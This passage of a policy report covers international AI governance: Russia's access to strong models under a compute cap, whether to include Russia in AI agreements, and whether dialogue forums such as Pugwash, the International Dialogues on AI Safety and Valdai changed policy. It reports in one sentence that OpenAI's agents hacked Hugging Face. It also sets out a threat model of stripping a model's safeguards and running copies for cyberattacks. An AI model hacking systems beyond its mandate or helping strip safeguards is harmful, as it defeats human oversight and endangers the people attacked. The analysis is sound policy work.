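| Train a model above the cap | Not soon, for lack of chips | Not soon, for lack of chips |
| Use a model trained at the cap | By theft or through a front company | Yes, from the day of release |
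| Remove a strong model's safeguards | Only after stealing it | Yes |
| Run a strong model on its own servers | Only after stealing it | Yes, in hundreds of copies |
| Block penalties in the Security Council | Yes | Yes |

The estimate of hundreds of copies assumes a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Such a model would fit in the memory of two of the Dell servers, so 1,111 servers could hold about 550 copies. Each copy can serve many users at once, so 550 are plenty for a campaign of cyberattacks.

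If members release their models openly, the cap would still limit what Russia can build but not what it can use. Letting Russia join would not fix this, because any other outsider could download the same models. The members would have to restrict open release, which would mostly be a problem for China, whose companies publish strong models and whose new organisation, WAICO, promotes open-source software. Russia's Security Council veto matters less than it seems, because members can refuse to sell chips without the Council's approval.

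### Including Russia during its war on Ukraine

Politicians have argued more about meeting Putin at all than about giving him a part in an AI agreement. According to the Bulgarian outlet Darik News, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the Shenzhen meeting important and considered it normal for the leaders of nuclear powers to meet and look for common positions. Trump goes further and wants Putin at the next G20 summit, in Florida. He also thinks there might have been no war if the G8 had not expelled Russia. That is doubtful, because Russia had already attacked Ukraine when the other members suspended it in 2014 for annexing Crimea.

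Rutte's argument applies well to military AI. Russia and the United States own almost nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and the last treaty limiting them, New START, expired in February 2026. A promise between Washington and Beijing to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions doesn't cover Russia's arsenal, which is several times the size of China's. Negotiating during a war also has a precedent. Richard Nixon signed the first strategic arms agreements in Moscow in May 1972, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam and weeks after he had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours.

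French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot considers the United States, China and the European Union the main powers, not Russia. He said that the three leaders in Shenzhen disagreed about practically everything and so could agree on nothing (Impacto Castex's *Xi, Trump y Putin celebraron una cumbre sobre desarme nuclear*), though they did sign a vague declaration. He has a good case for his ranking on civilian AI, since Europe has ASML, Mistral and a large market with binding rules. Volodymyr Zelensky objected that decisions about Ukraine must not be taken without Ukraine, and Trump says he agrees. An AI agreement need not decide anything about Ukraine, but it could do so indirectly if Russia asked for an end to chip sanctions as a condition of joining, since some of those chips would probably end up in drones.

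Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a broader case for leaving out hostile states in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the lead in AI, deny adversaries access to chips, and later offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Russia would then have a reason to join eventually, but as a nuclear power that had fallen behind, it would also have reason to disrupt the leaders in the meantime.

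Russia's recent record is the best argument for caution. It suspended its participation in New START in 2023, while the treaty was still in force, and left the agreement on Ukrainian grain exports the same year. Other governments should therefore prefer arrangements that would still be useful if Russia left. A channel for reporting AI incidents and a public promise to leave decisions on nuclear launches to people both meet that condition. Russia already belongs to a UN directory for cyber incidents that works much like the proposed channel. Neither proposal would require anyone to lift sanctions or sell Russia chips. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after Shenzhen that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, so their diplomats could raise both proposals in those talks.

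## Whether dialogue forums change what governments do

Scientists proposed international arrangements for AI emergencies in 2024, two years before Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents. The scientists may have persuaded the governments, but officials could have thought of the channel themselves, because rival governments have had hotlines for other dangers since the 1960s. The accidents of 2026 could also have convinced them.

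### How a forum could affect policy

The table lists four ways a dialogue forum might change policy and the evidence a historian would need to confirm each.

| What happens | What would show an effect | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from rival countries agree on a text | Letters or diaries in which participants change their minds | They already agreed before they met |
| Officials adopt the experts' wording | Successive drafts, or an official who remembers the source | The phrase was already common |
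| Contacts survive a crisis | Messages that reached a government and altered a decision | The experts kept meeting, but no official listened |
| A leader tests an idea in public | Officials who revise a plan because of the reaction | The leader had already decided |

Governments tend to allow unofficial meetings when they already want better relations. Meetings and agreements can therefore occur together even if the meetings achieve nothing. Privacy helps participants speak freely but leaves historians with little evidence, so much of the argument rests on a few well-documented cases.

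### Pugwash and the missile-defence treaty

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the village in Nova Scotia where twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, first met in 1957. Participants came as private individuals, although the Soviet authorities chose and watched the Soviet delegates and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda.

Historians credit Pugwash most often with helping to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to think such defences dangerous. If one country built them, its rival would add warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the enemy's surviving missiles.

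The American physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that American scientists put the case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was sceptical that January but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after several informal meetings. Few records of Soviet scientists' opinions survive, so this is unusually good evidence that dialogue changed a participant's mind.

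*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) goes further, crediting Pugwash and a related Soviet–American study group with a radical change in the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence. The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista also thinks the scientists mattered, and has traced how they could have reached the leadership. Several had personal or professional connections to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, and an argument between Soviet delegates at a 1967 conference attracted the leaders' attention.

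Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, made a more modest claim in Spencer's interview, *The impact of Pugwash*. He called the early meetings largely an education for the scientists on both sides, and thought the effect of that education could be seen in missile defence. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, claimed far more in 1972, attributing six arms agreements to Pugwash proposals. However, he was reporting to the academy that sent the Soviet delegates, which gave him good reason to be generous about Pugwash's influence.

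The evidence is weakest for the last step, from the scientists to the leaders, because hardly any records show what the scientists told them. In June 1967, three years after the American scientists made their case, Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected limits on missile defence when President Lyndon Johnson's government proposed them. Soviet leaders later heard the same arguments from American officials during the formal negotiations. The Soviet leaders also wanted an arms agreement for its own sake, and their missile defences had performed badly. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that Pugwash's private meetings and complicated structure make its influence hard to study.

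Most likely, the scientists made an unfamiliar argument familiar, which was useful once Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. The Americans had brought the policy with them to Pugwash, so the scientists did not invent it there.

The contacts also lasted into the 1980s, a much worse period. When President Ronald Reagan wanted to build defences in space, a committee of Soviet scientists asked American colleagues in an open letter whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Von Hippel and colleagues, in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, report that the Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the 1972 treaty strengthened. The Soviet committee advised its government to choose cheaper countermeasures rather than copy the American plan. The government was short of money and might have preferred these anyway, but it had the scientists' studies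 to justify the choice.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety between Chinese and Western scientists. In their Beijing statement, the participants recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) see the dialogues as a complement to official contacts, though Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs them.

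The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 47 signatories, of whom Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao are the best known. Some have direct access to government, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI Safety Institute. None of the 47 has a Russian affiliation, though the list may be incomplete, as it gives only one signatory for the 2025 meeting in Shanghai. Russians may also be absent because the organisers concentrated on countries that build the most advanced models.

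The participants issued a statement at each of the four meetings between 2023 and 2025. Several official texts resemble them:

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for | Similar official text |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Coordinated action on frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against self-replication, deceiving developers and helping to build weapons of mass destruction | Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, May 2024 |
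| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, evidence of safety from developers, research on verification | US–China incident channel, September 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests, monitoring after release, red lines that others can verify | Chinese framework naming loss of control, September 2025 |

The Venice statement was the most detailed. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) summarises its requests for independent audits and for states to cooperate in emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that the scientists also suggested that countries could make market access depend on meeting global standards.

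#### Why resemblance is weak evidence

The resemblance between the first pair of texts in the table is misleading. The scientists published their statement on 31 October 2023, and governments issued the Bletchley Declaration the next day. Diplomats must have settled most of the declaration's wording before they could read the statement. The two texts are alike because they drew on the same concerns and some of the same experts.

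Ideas can also pass from policy advisers to the scientists in a dialogue. The Venice participants called AI safety a global public good, but Chinese policy advisers had published a similar proposal with the Shanghai AI Lab two months earlier, and two of the lab's researchers then signed the Venice statement. The scientists may therefore have adopted a Chinese policy idea. If so, its later appearance in Chinese policy would be poor evidence that they influenced the government.

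Governments may also be responding to events or public campaigns. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal for incident notices on 20 September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments a reason to want such notices whether or not their officials knew of the Venice dialogue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines among four priorities for the UN in July 2026, according to IISD (2026). By then Nobel laureates and AI developers had campaigned publicly for red lines, so the Beijing statement was only one possible source.

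The Chinese case is more promising because the scientists met senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, though that may have been politeness. Chinese concern about loss of control has persisted. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called in September 2026 for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, a day after the authorities published a third version of their safety framework. But Wen Gao and his colleagues had written about the same danger in 2021, before the dialogues existed. Minutes or drafts from the Chinese side would show whether the meetings had any effect.

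The dialogues may have had more effect on companies than on governments. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments on severe risks. IAPS, an American think tank, knows of fewer warnings about catastrophe from the leaders of Chinese AI companies than from American ones, so Zhang's signature was informative. But he may have made both decisions for the same reason, rather than the first leading to the second. Companies matter more to these dialogues than they did to Pugwash, because private developers, unlike the makers of nuclear missiles, can build and release a frontier model without a government order.

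The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say these talks helped prepare the US and Chinese governments' meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. This is plausible, since the experts began discussing the same subject five years before the governments met, but officials who prepared the Geneva meeting would need to confirm it.

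### AI Safety Connect

Ministers take part in the discussions at AI Safety Connect. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had co-founded the policy group The Future Society, held the first meeting alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. The second took place alongside the UN General Assembly that September. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, lists speakers including the foreign minister of Finland, the digital minister of Singapore, Bengio, and a vice-dean of Tsinghua's AI governance institute.

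The third meeting was in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a disagreement there about what to do first. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, wanted governments and companies to coordinate their incident reporting, which could lead to an international response centre. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, thought the greatest danger was the race between laboratories and wanted them to slow down.

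Governments later took up incident reporting in the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the US–China channel. They have been far less willing to ask for a slowdown. This resembles Pugwash, where Soviet leaders accepted a limit on weapons that were not working well anyway. Experts seem most likely to succeed with proposals that require governments to give up little.

Finland's president helped launch the Call for Control a year after his foreign minister spoke at AI Safety Connect. This is weak evidence of the forum's influence, because organisers invite ministers who are already interested. Stronger evidence would be a sceptical minister changing the country's policy after attending.

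Singapore's digital minister said in New Delhi that her country would update its list of priorities for safety research. Singapore updated the list after a scientific meeting in May 2026, with contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute, among others (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus*, 2026). The government was already preparing the update when she spoke, so the forum publicised the plan but did not prompt it. Singapore's own method is more direct than a dialogue forum because the government invites the scientists itself and can fund what they recommend.

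Neither published account of the New York and New Delhi meetings mentions a Russian speaker. Russian diplomats could still hear the same arguments at the official meetings next door.

### Valdai as a stage and as a source

At Valdai, unlike at these forums, a head of state answers questions for hours. Scholars disagree about who benefits. In *Lonely Power* (2010), the Russian political scientist Lilia Shevtsova criticised Western guests for helping the Kremlin improve its image. In *Putin's Propaganda Machine* (2015), the Dutch scholar Marcel Van Herpen treats the club as an instrument of Russian soft power. The format supports their criticism, since the hosts choose the guests, and anyone who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be polite.

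Western specialists have also learned a lot at Valdai. Fiona Hill, a British-American scholar, questioned Putin at several meetings and co-wrote a critical study of him. She then handled Russia on the US National Security Council from 2017 to 2019. Her access to Putin therefore informed American policy, though probably not in the way the hosts wanted.

Russian guests have sometimes argued with the president too. In 2013 the opposition politician Vladimir Ryzhkov asked Putin about an amnesty for people arrested after a protest in Moscow. Putin did not rule it out, and that December parliament passed an amnesty that freed some of them. The amnesty also marked the twentieth anniversary of the constitution, so Ryzhkov's question may not have caused it.

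Ten years later Sergei Karaganov, a foreign-policy scholar who wanted Russia to threaten nuclear use more readily, asked Putin at Valdai whether it was time to lower the threshold in Russia's nuclear doctrine. Putin said he saw no need. But in November 2024 he approved a doctrine with a lower threshold, shortly after the United States had let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Valdai's contribution is uncertain, because Karaganov had also made his case in print and the American decision gave Putin a separate reason for the change.

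At the same session in 2023, Putin said that parliament could withdraw Russia's ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. Four weeks later he signed the law withdrawing it. This is the clearest link between a Valdai meeting and a policy, but it was Putin who suggested the idea to parliament, and the experts were the audience.

#### Valdai's AI ideas in policy

Sovereign AI is the best candidate for an AI policy influenced by Valdai. Putin promoted the idea there in November 2024, and the 2026 law named a category of models after it. However, he had already complained about foreign bias in Western models at the AI Journey conference in 2023. At Valdai in October 2026, he insisted that people must take the final decisions, and he later proposed limiting AI agents, but Russia had submitted a similar idea to a UN commission in 2025.

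Neither sequence points to the club's experts as the source. *Rewiring*, the club circle's report on AI and power, would provide a better test because it set out its recommendations before any ministry could adopt them. If a later Russian strategy used one of these recommendations in recognisable form, researchers could compare the texts and ask officials where it came from.

#### Fewer Western guests on the stage

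The Kremlin counted 108 participants from 25 countries at Valdai in 2014, fewer than attended in 2025. The guests who appeared beside Putin give some idea of how many participants came from the West, which these totals do not show. In 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, he shared the stage with a former French prime minister and a former Austrian chancellor. In 2019 he appeared with the leaders of Azerbaijan, Jordan, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he has usually appeared with only the moderator.

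In May 2024 the European Union banned broadcasts by RIA Novosti, one of the club's founders, and that September the United States imposed sanctions on its parent company, Rossiya Segodnya. These measures apply to a media group and do not forbid scholars to attend a conference, but they give Western universities reason to check who is paying for a scholar's accommodation.

### Where Russian and Western experts still meet

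Pugwash still has a Russian committee at the Academy of Sciences and held a conference in Hiroshima in November 2025. It still focuses mainly on nuclear weapons, so it would suit a discussion of AI in early-warning systems.

The visible contacts on AI are mostly multilateral, in the UN's Scientific Panel and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. China provides another meeting place through the World Internet Conference, whose founders include Chinese companies and state bodies as well as GSMA, the London-based association of mobile operators. MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Participates in Discussion on Global AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes Abramova's part in a joint study on AI safety for the conference.

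Meeting in a third country or at the UN avoids several obstacles. The Russian authorities closed the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office in April 2022, and they can prosecute Russians for taking part in the work of foreign groups they call "undesirable", such as the Atlantic Council in Washington. Many Western universities have ended their institutional ties with Russia.

Chinese experts have much easier access to the West. Besides its talks with Brookings, Tsinghua held four meetings on AI and security with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the dialogue with Tsinghua survived because neither government wants AI to cause an accidental escalation, and that it did not depend on mutual trust.

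Russia and the United States have the same interest and far more nuclear warheads. They could also discuss verification. In Zhao's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), Siddiqui says that rivals could work together at fairly low risk on ways to check compliance, and that the hardest political questions need small groups with a narrow subject. For example, a few Russian and American specialists could study how an AI warning system should report its uncertainty to the officer on duty, without exchanging models or chips. The Pugwash case suggests they would need people in both governments who were willing to read the results.
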